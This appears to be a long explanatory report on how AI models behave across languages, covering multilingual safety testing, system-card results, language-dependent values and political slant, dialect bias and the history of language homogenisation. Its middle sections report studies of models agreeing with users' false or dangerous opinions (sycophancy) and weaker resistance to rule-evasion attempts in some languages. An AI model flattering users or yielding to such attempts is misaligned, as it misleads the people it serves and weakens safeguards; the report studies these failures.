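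The most direct check was to train two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 examples in six languages. One copy also got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 additional ordinary examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. This matches the pattern in the released Qwen3 and is what one would expect if English safety training and its drawbacks only partly carry over to other languages. As Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not reproduce the opposite pattern in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

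The method needs a version of each model without safety training, so outside researchers can use it only on open models.

### A joint test by national institutes

Governments have also begun to jointly test safety across languages. Singapore led an exercise in which Australia, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Canada, the UK, France and the European Union took part through their AI safety institutes or other public bodies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages: Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's rules.

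People then checked whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Answers in other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as Swahili, tended to do slightly worse than those in English, by no more than about 10% to 15%. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% in one model and 14% in the other.

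The two models were weakest against attempts to get round their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Swahili, their scores differed by as much as 31 points on the same type of harm, so a single figure for AI safety in Swahili would mean little.

The exercise also tested whether another AI model could replace the human checkers. The AI judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in the other four languages, which include Swahili, so the AI judge's reliability did not depend simply on how much text a language has. The most common cause of disagreement was answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the AI judge often accepted.

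Error rates like these are as large as many of the differences between languages that researchers want to measure. Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and GPT-5.2, at 93% to 97%, but on only 300 answers. Two of the paper's authors did the checking, using Google Translate for most of the languages.

The checkers also noticed problems that a safety score leaves out. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. Refusals in Farsi gave reasons or legal alternatives, as in other languages, but the supporting information was poorer than in English. Answers in Farsi were also sometimes less direct. When asked about denying girls an education, a model firmly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi. The Canadian checker suggests that this may reflect politeness, since Farsi speakers can find a blunt refusal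 rude, but warns that a mild answer could leave a harmful belief unchallenged.

Legal differences make it even harder to use the same test for every language. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

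Vij and colleagues call the results indicative, because they ran most of the tests only once and had few checkers for each language. Single runs are a particular problem for low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often answered the same request safely on one attempt and harmfully on the next.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a false or dangerous opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (June 2026) tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters for it. They gave each model a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They scored each reply by the probability the model assigned to it, averaged over the reply's tokens. The table shows how often the agreeing reply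 scored higher.

| Model | 19 languages with the most text | 14 languages with less | 5 languages with the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Spanish and Arabic are in the first group, Hindi and Tamil in the second, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese in the third. Sarvam's model, Sarvam-M, did as well in the second group as in the first but much worse in the third.

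Shah and colleagues interpret the rise as a collapse of alignment, but some models may simply not understand Khmer or Lao well enough to tell the two replies apart. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, and most of the high figures are close to 50%. The gaps between the first and third groups were also much the same for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, as poor comprehension would produce. In Qwen2.5, for instance, they were 18.2 points for neutral topics and 19.8 for the most sensitive ones.

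Several models preferred the agreeing reply over 70% of the time on the most sensitive topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so poor comprehension is not the whole explanation. But the models did not write replies in this test, so the figures do not show how often they would agree with a user in a real conversation.

### What companies report about their newest models

The best evidence on the strongest models comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Their language coverage has varied. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (August 2025), which covers Claude Opus 4.1, gives results for single requests tested only in English.

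In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covered seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The differences between them were minimal. Overall, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused 0.06% of harmless ones.

These results suggest that a leading model can be about equally safe in several widely used languages without refusing many requests it should answer. They don't cover Swahili or Javanese, where GPT models did worst in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and they may not hold for later models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it still rarely refused harmless ones.

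Public tests have similar gaps. Mustafa and Wu found that only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten capability benchmarks. The languages with the most safety tests written by native speakers, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tended to have institutions that paid for the tests. Of the 37 benchmarks, 34 used only text.

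### The precedent of Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's expansion in Myanmar is the best-known case of a technology company serving a language it could barely monitor. Millions of people there got their news mainly from Facebook, and some users, including military officers, spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 could speak Burmese. From August 2017 the army drove over 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and its response as slow and ineffective.

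Facebook's software did not make up for its shortage of staff. Many people in Myanmar typed Burmese in Zawgyi, a text encoding incompatible with Unicode, which made it harder for the software to recognise abusive posts. In November 2018 the company admitted that it had not done enough. By then it had about a hundred reviewers who spoke the country's languages.

AI companies could repeat part of this mistake. A company can offer a chatbot in Burmese long before it has anyone who can read the answers, and good results in English or Hindi will not reveal problems in Burmese. Of the tests above, only the one by Shah and colleagues includes Burmese, and it covers none of the leading commercial models.

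Facebook's software showed hateful posts to large numbers of people, whereas a chatbot's answer normally reaches one person. A weak safeguard in Burmese would most resemble the Myanmar case if people used a chatbot to write propaganda in bulk and posted it on social media. Facebook's English-speaking reviewers could not judge Burmese posts at all. A chatbot company, however, controls how its model is trained, and some safety training carries over between languages, so the model may refuse a dangerous request in Burmese even if the company employs no Burmese speakers.

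Private conversations make harm harder to discover. In Myanmar, local campaigners could see hateful posts and report them to Facebook, though the company was slow to act. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in Burmese, that person may be the only one who sees it, and may not realise it is wrong.

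## Values and political content that change with the language

A model can be safe and useful in two languages and still give different advice in each. Anthropic found that Claude tends to be more encouraging in Hindi and Arabic and more critical in English and Russian. Other researchers found that models describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Many of the differences are modest, and some may come from how testers worded or translated their questions. How much a model's answers should vary by language is also unsettled.

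### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 real conversations in which users set a task with no single right answer, such as advising on a job offer. Anthropic drew the conversations equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with about 5,000 for each model in each language.

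A "value" here means a quality that an answer displays, such as encouragement or accuracy. Anthropic started with 3,307 of them from an earlier study and merged similar ones into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to appear together. Warm answers, for example, are often encouraging and less often rigorous. Anthropic used a statistical method to turn these patterns into four axes:

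| Axis | What the two ends mean | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Going along with the user, or warning of risks | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouraging the user, or stressing accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished answer | Dutch; Indonesian |

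Languages differed most on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often used polite language, joked and praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so friendlier users or lighter subjects do not fully explain the Hindi result.

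Conversations vary a lot around these averages. For scale, Anthropic found that on the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. One user would hardly notice a gap of that size between two languages, but it could matter over millions of conversations.

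The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026). Language accounts for only part of that. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and may have counted ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. Anthropic checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias.

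Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The text in some languages may include more professional writing, which could make answers more formal or exacting. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

### Opinions on contested topics

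Asking models for opinions directly produces larger differences on some subjects. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small experiment from March 2026, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to score topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. Each model scored each topic 20 times in each of four languages. Scores for homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex were generally lower in Arabic, and scores for Islam, Christianity and religion were higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less between languages.

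Some results do not fit a simple cultural explanation. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese. Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. The 20 repetitions show that a model answers one translated prompt consistently, but another translation might produce a different score.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) measured how much wording matters. It tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages, which produced about 74,000 passages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of the topic, ten against it and ten neutral ones, each from a different prompt. A simple classifier learned to tell the first two groups apart, then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). If a model's neutral passages on immigration averaged 0.2 in Thai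 and −0.3 in English, they would be more favourable to immigration in Thai than in English.

About 88% of the variation was between passages on the same topic, by the same model, in the same language, which Amayuelas and colleagues attribute to the wording of the prompts. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explained about five times as much variation as the choice of model, but only about 7% of the total.

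No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a general label such as "more conservative in Arabic" would be wrong. The effect of language was strongest for democracy and gender and weakest for renewable energy, and it matched known cultural differences between countries no better than chance.

All 11 models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused part of the pattern. Swapping one word for a near-synonym within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, more than half the shift from changing the language (0.284) and larger than the shift from changing the model (0.085).

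Models' practical advice seems to vary less between languages than their scores do. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, paid people to translate 15 questions into five languages, then put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model three times in each language, including English. The models mostly gave the same advice everywhere. For example, when a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, every model told her it was not her fault. The clearest exception was DeepSeek's advice to someone planning to join a protest against labour laws. In English it helped the person reassure a worried sister, while in Chinese it also suggested safer alternatives, such as a lawful petition.

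Piper noticed that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reasoned in English before answering in another language, which could explain why its answers were so similar. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested this idea on nine models with nearly 1,900 moral dilemmas. They presented each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and told the models to reason in one or the other. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the models' verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma (3.5 points).

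In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. A developer could reduce such differences by making the model always reason in English, but its Chinese answers might then rely more on assumptions common in English text.

### How a state's publications reach a model

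A government can influence what a model learns without controlling the company that builds it. If it scripts news articles and bans critical ones, much of the political text in the country's language will favour the government. Models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question, so people who ask in the country's language may get answers more favourable to the government.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, with news articles that the state had scripted or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders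 or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread through other websites.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it by giving commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

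They then trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on similar events and a random sample of Chinese web text had weaker effects. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was not an autocracy, although the original model had answered that it was.

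Commercial models showed a similar difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China without knowing which answers came from Chinese prompts. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt to be more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they did so about 50% of the time.

Finally, they tested models on about 134 questions for each of 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models' answers were more favourable to its government in its own language than in English. Those models are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later test of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

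The case is strong but indirect. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment shows cause and effect, but articles added late in training probably influence a model more than the same articles mixed into its original data. Writing about their own work in Good Authority, the researchers also report no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models this way.

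Companies' training decisions can produce a national slant too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after alignment training. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Before alignment training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, though only Qwen clearly favoured China afterwards.

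Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from alignment training, not pretraining, but their evidence does not rule out the effect that Waight and colleagues found. After training their Llama models on the Chinese articles, Waight and colleagues also gave them ordinary alignment training in English, and the slant remained. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may have preferences before alignment training that a forced choice fails to reveal. Five of their seven assistants were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, but that could be chance.

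Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages with little training text and speakers who live mainly in one country. Turkmen fits that description, since Turkmenistan's government tightly controls the press, and people elsewhere publish little in the language.

### One standard or local norms

Some people want a model to apply the same standard of conduct in every language. Piper argues that a model is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, whatever most speakers of the language believe. Piper also values having people around the world share one reality. Others want models to adapt to each community's norms, because advice that suits Sweden may be useless or dangerous in Bangladesh.

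Claude has applied close to a single standard to contested moral questions. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each, and compared the answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, they were more extreme than any country's average.

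That last result is less dramatic than it sounds. Claude rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. An average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10, so many people in those countries probably agree with Claude. Pourdavood also chose questions that countries disagree on most.

Pourdavood sent requests for advice that matched the survey questions, each once without a location and once with each of 12 countries named. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, the advice reflected the same position whether or not the request named a country. This experiment varied the stated country, not the language, so it does not conflict with Anthropic's results.

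Anthropic's example of feedback on a business plan shows how far the two positions can agree. Suppose a shopkeeper expects a second shop to earn 80,000 rupees a month, but the loan would cost 100,000. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's stated standard for advice includes being willing to "speak frankly or push back when something seems incorrect". A Hindi answer could praise the shopkeeper's ambition first, then raise the loan as a polite question, and still meet that standard. A Russian answer might start with the shortfall. Both would be fine if the shopkeeper understood that the plan loses money.

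A warmer answer is a problem if it leaves out the shortfall. We can't tell from Anthropic's results how often this happens, because the warmth-to-rigour axis combines tone with substance, such as correcting errors. A better test would put the same flaw into matching plans in Hindi and Russian, then ask native speakers who had read the feedback whether they would take the loan.

Taboo subjects are harder to handle. In Piper's test, a parent who disapproved of homosexuality asked what to say to a gay son. In every language tested, ChatGPT advised the parent not to judge him and recommended resources friendly to gay people. In a country where gay sex is a crime, contacting a local group or telling relatives could expose the son to arrest or violence. A good answer there would warn the parent of this risk, and the model could do so without agreeing that the son has done wrong.

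A user's language doesn't reliably show when that warning is needed. A parent writing in English from Uganda, where gay sex is illegal, needs it more than one writing in Arabic from Paris. The warning has to depend on the parent's country, which the model can get with a question if the conversation doesn't reveal it.

The two positions really conflict if the parent asks whether the son has sinned. Someone who wants one standard might want the model to defend the son's equality in every language, while someone who favours local norms might want it to explain what the parent's religion teaches, including where believers disagree. A purely secular answer may mean little to a devout parent, but adopting the community's majority view takes sides against the son, who also belongs to that community.

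Training text is also an unreliable record of a community's norms, particularly where the state controls what people may publish. Anthropic says deciding how Claude should vary between languages would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers, and it has proposed interviewing users about how the differences affect them.

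## Homogenisation, from school policy to language models

A model may give different advice in each language, and it may also make people's languages more alike. Homogenisation is the loss of difference between languages, dialects or ways of writing as people move towards a dominant form. States have long promoted it through schools and offices. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes writing styles more alike, thin evidence that it does the same to dialects, and very weak evidence that it leads people to give up their languages.

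### How France spread French

States have usually homogenised language by picking a standard language and requiring it in schools, courts and offices. People who speak something else must learn the standard or risk losing jobs, lawsuits and respect, and many stop teaching their own language to their children. Choosing a standard has caused bitter conflict in India, but the policy largely succeeded in France.

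Homogenisation in France began in August 1539, when the Ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts required legal documents to be in French. Its main target was Latin, according to Blanc and Kubo's paper *French* (2023), and ordinary people went on speaking their own languages.

Early in 1794 the Revolution's leaders turned to the language people spoke. Barère's *Rapport du comité de salut public sur les idiomes* warned that France's enemies were exploiting citizens who spoke a different language from that of public instruction. Parliament voted to send teachers of French to the areas where the language was least known. On 4 June the deputy Henri Grégoire asked for much more. His *Rapport du représentant Grégoire* estimated that at least 6 million people knew no French, that as many again could barely hold a conversation in it, and that no more than 3 million spoke it "purely". By these estimates many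 more than 3 million could get by in French, though historians often cite that figure as the number who could speak it at all.

Grégoire's main argument was about equality. The Republic had opened public office to everyone. If people who could not write French took office, they would draft bad laws, and if they stayed out, an educated few would become a new aristocracy. He also argued that citizens had to understand the laws they obeyed. He reported that people in some villages had thought the word "decree" meant an arrest warrant.

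Most of the report's measures relied on persuasion, such as patriotic songs, newspapers and short pamphlets on farming and the weather. Under stricter measures, local councils would debate only in French, and couples would have to show that they could read, write and speak it before they married. An address in the name of the Convention nationale, the parliament of the time, urged citizens to speak only French. On 20 July 1794 a decree extended the 1539 rule to local languages, but Robespierre fell a few days later and the government then suspended the decree.

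Schools spread French after the decrees had failed to. A law of June 1833, named after the education minister François Guizot, required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to build a school for boys. The state approved the textbooks, trained the teachers and sent inspectors. One of Guizot's advisers wanted each school to be "a colony of French language in a conquered land". In March 1882, according to *The Story of French and How it Became a Remarkably Popular Language* (2020), Jules Ferry got a law passed that made primary schooling compulsory.

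Blanc and Kubo used the 500-inhabitant threshold to measure how state schooling changed local speech. Villages just above it had to build a school, while otherwise similar villages just below it did not. Around 1900 a researcher had travelled through rural France and written down how people in 577 municipalities said the same words. For "sky", some places in the south-west used the French *ciel* and others the Occitan *cel* or *ceu*. Blanc and Kubo scored how far each place's words were from French and found that state schooling had cut the distance by at least 20%.

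This is unusually strong evidence that schooling changed how people spoke. But the survey covered only Romance languages, which leaves out Breton and Basque, and it recorded the usual speech of a place rather than how many people had switched to French. In a later version of the work, *The Making of France*, Blanc (2026) argues that homogenisation also depended on local educated elites and on people's demand for education.

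French was already gaining prestige before the state had many schools. Around 1774, according to Grégoire, people in Périgueux were ashamed to be heard speaking French. Twenty years later, he expected they would soon be ashamed to speak anything else.

Speakers of France's regional languages were humiliated at school and excluded from public life, and the shame lasted. In Occitan, the language of southern France, the word *vergonha* ("shame") now also refers to this treatment. Schools used books such as *Le Tour de la France par deux enfants* (1877) to teach children to see themselves as French. Maillard (2019) takes that book as a starting point in *Rewriting the Nation*. French is now the country's only official language, and most of the regional languages are endangered.

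Fouka (2023) contrasts the French case with the United States in the early 20th century, where similar school language laws had no such effect. Such laws can even backfire, because parents who object may teach their children more of the home culture.

### The Soviet turn to Russian

The Soviet Union began with the opposite policy. Lenin expected people to learn Russian because it was useful, and thought that forcing it on them would drive them away. From 1921, Soviet linguists created 52 new alphabets and reformed 16 others, according to *Language of Lullabies* (Green, 1997). By 1934 publishers were producing textbooks in 104 languages, up from 25 a decade earlier. In the 1938–39 school year, teachers taught in more than 70 languages, including 22 in Uzbekistan.

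By then Stalin had turned against what he called exaggerated respect for national languages. His purges killed or removed many of the educated people who wrote in them. In March 1938 a decree made Russian a compulsory subject in every school, and officials began to replace Latin-based alphabets with Cyrillic ones. Green considers the decree partly symbolic. Enforcement was weak, and pupils still learned their other subjects in their own language.

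That last protection ended under Khrushchev. A provision known as Thesis 19, in a law of 24 December 1958, let parents choose the language of their child's school. Pupils at Russian schools no longer had to study the republic's language, and pupils at other schools no longer had to study Russian. The languages were now formally equal, but a child who wanted a career in science or government needed Russian, so many parents chose Russian schools. Green adds that officials pressed some parents to do so. Supporters presented the proposal as a democratic reform, but it "provoked vehement opposition" in Latvia and other republics, according to Loader (2016).

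The number of languages used for teaching in Soviet schools fell sharply. Shelestyuk, in *Soviet Language Policy and Education in the Post-WWII Period*, counts 47 in the Russian republic in the early 1960s and 17 in 1982, when schools taught another 49 languages only as subjects. In Uzbekistan the number fell from 22 in 1939 to 7 in 1962. Most of the Uzbek period came before the 1958 law, so the law cannot explain the whole decline.

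Shelestyuk is more sympathetic to the policy than Green and points out that schools teaching in many smaller languages lacked the textbooks for eight or ten years of teaching. *Equality, Efficiency, and Politics in Soviet Bilingual Education Policy, 1934-1980* examined data on school languages over nearly half a century and found that, contrary to the usual account, official policy had not swung sharply back and forth between the centre and the republics. Counts of teaching languages also do not show how many children stopped speaking one.

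### A model of two competing languages

In 2003 the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz proposed an equation for what happens when two languages compete for the same speakers:

dx/dt = c[(1 − x)x^a·s − x(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)]

Here x is the share of the population that speaks language X, and everyone else speaks language Y. The status of X, s, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how useful or prestigious X is compared with Y, whose status is 1 − s. The constant c sets the speed of change, and the constant a sets how strongly a language's size attracts new speakers.

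The first term in the bracket represents people switching from Y to X. The share of people who could switch is 1 − x, and each is more likely to do so if X has many speakers and high status. The second term represents people switching from X to Y. If X has 70% of the speakers and a status of 0.4, and a is 1.31, the first term is 0.3 × 0.7^1.31 × 0.4 = 0.075 and the second is 0.7 × 0.3^1.31 × 0.6 = 0.087. More people leave X than join it, so X shrinks even though most people speak it.

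The tipping point is the share at which the two flows are equal:

(1 − x)x^a·s = x(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and rearranging gives:

x ÷ (1 − x) = [(1 − s) ÷ s]^(1/(a − 1))

At equal status, s is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, and x is one half. At a status of 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5^3.23, or about 3.7, so x is 3.7 ÷ 4.7, or 79%. A language above the tipping point grows until everyone speaks it, and a language below it dies out.

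| Status of the language | Share of speakers it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 94% |

Abrams and Strogatz got the value of 1.31 for a by fitting the equation to historical data on the decline of languages such as Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua, as *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010) recounts. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) calls the result bad news for minority languages, which will probably disappear unless they can stay out of the competition. If a were below 1, both languages could survive whatever their status, according to *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021). But *Analytic solution of a model of language competition with bilingualism* (2013) notes that no study with real data had yet found the conditions this requires.

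The equation assumes that everyone speaks either X or Y, but a Welsh speaker who learns English usually still speaks Welsh. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* adds a third group, who speak both, and a number k for how similar the languages are. When speakers of one language take up the other, k is the share who keep both. At k = 0 nobody keeps both, and the model reduces to the original equation.

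The extended model fits the history of Galicia, in north-west Spain, where most people speak both Galician and Spanish. The fitted values were 0.26 for the status of Galician, 1.50 for a and 0.80 for k. In the original equation, the same values of status and a would mean that Galician needed 89% of the population to survive. In the extended model, which includes bilingual speakers, both languages can survive if they are similar enough.

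Similarity does not guarantee that both languages survive, however. Occitan and French are both Romance languages, but Blanc and Kubo describe Occitan as nearly extinct. Government policy matters too. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* notes that two languages can coexist, as in Canada, if s changes in response to events, as it might when a government supports a declining language.

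The quality of AI models in a language might count as part of s, but the equation cannot be used to estimate how much a chatbot would change s. Researchers estimated s by fitting curves to counts of speakers from before chatbots existed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of people in a region speak X and that its status is equal to Y's. X is then well above its tipping point of 50%. If better chatbots, tutors and search tools in Y lowered the status of X to 0.4, the tipping point would rise to 79% and X would start to decline.

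### Whether AI makes people switch languages

The claim that AI leads people to give up their languages has the least support. The most relevant evidence is Daepp and Slaughter's finding that Copilot users in Asia and Africa leaned towards English. But a Nigerian student who writes to a chatbot in English may still speak Yoruba at home. The original Abrams–Strogatz equation leaves out bilingual speakers like this student.

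Unlike French village schools, chatbots are something nobody has to use, and they will usually try to answer in whatever language the user writes. The closer comparison is Thesis 19, which let Soviet parents choose the language of schooling. Many chose Russian because it offered their children more. If a model gives better answers in English, its users have a similar incentive to use English. The incentive is weaker because a chatbot user can change language with the next message, while a parent who picks a school picks the language of a child's education for years.

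The loss could still come gradually. A language may disappear first from homework and job applications, then from conversations about technical subjects, while families go on using it at home. To find out whether AI contributes, researchers would have to follow families for years, record which language parents use with their children, and compare places where models work well in the local language with similar places where they do not.

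### Pressure on dialects

Researchers have shown more clearly that models judge people by their dialect. In Germany, more than 40% of the population speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Alemannic, with the same sentences in standard German. Every model they tested linked the dialect speakers with more negative adjectives, and the same bias affected the models' decisions about them.

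Bui and colleagues also found that models showed more bias when told that someone speaks a dialect than when given sentences in that dialect. This was surprising because earlier research had found little bias when a prompt openly named a person's social group. Training that stops a model from insulting people by race or religion may not protect speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

African American Vernacular English, which many Black Americans speak, gets similar treatment. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. All ten associated the variety with more negative adjectives when the prompt presented the speaker as a possible roommate, and nine did so for a neighbour. A company therefore does not escape this bias by avoiding American models. The paper attributes the bias to web text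 that all the developers share. That is plausible, but the developers also copy one another's training methods.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) follows matching texts in several English dialects through the tokeniser, pretraining, later training and everyday use, and reports bias at every stage. This bias exists even though English has more training data than any other language, so more data for a language does not by itself help speakers of its less prestigious dialects.

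These experiments show that using a dialect puts speakers at a disadvantage, which could give them a reason to hide it. They don't show that dialects are disappearing. If an employer uses a model to sort written applications, for example, a Bavarian applicant would be wise to write in standard German. Most already do because German schools teach the standard and employers expect it, so AI adds to a much older pressure.

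There is some evidence that standard British and American English are becoming more alike. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained programs to guess an author's native language from the summary of a scientific paper. One program scored 0.565 out of 1 at recognising British English in papers from 2015 or earlier, but only 0.235 in papers from 2023 to 2025. It labelled most of the British papers it got wrong as American. The scores come from 50 papers per period in one field of computer science, and scientific summaries are far from everyday speech. Evidence as good as that from France would need recordings of the same words in many places, some where people use AI heavily and some where they do not.

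### Writing that becomes more alike

The evidence is strongest for convergence in writing style, because researchers can randomly assign people to write with or without AI. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, did this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

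The suggestions tended to be Western. The most common ones included pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. With AI, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They named different foods, and they also described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider might. When a writer had already mentioned something Indian, GPT-4o tended to suggest Indian things too, so its suggestions depended heavily on the first few words.

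Indian participants also relied more on the AI, which wrote an average of 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Overall, the average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans, and the difference between those savings could be due to chance.

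Another of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of the tasks and Americans in 59.4%, which Agarwal and colleagues call a significant difference. But when they repeatedly resampled their data, each figure typically varied by four or five points, about as much as the gap between them. The evidence for the shift in style does not depend on this comparison, but it comes from a single session with an older model, and from online workers who mostly had university degrees and wrote in English.

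Other experiments, which did not compare countries, also found that using a model makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large computing conference, reviews several of them. In one, people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced more similar essays. In another, a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. A third found the same similarity in brainstorming, although each person felt more productive. Using models from different developers may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites work in which styles converged even then.

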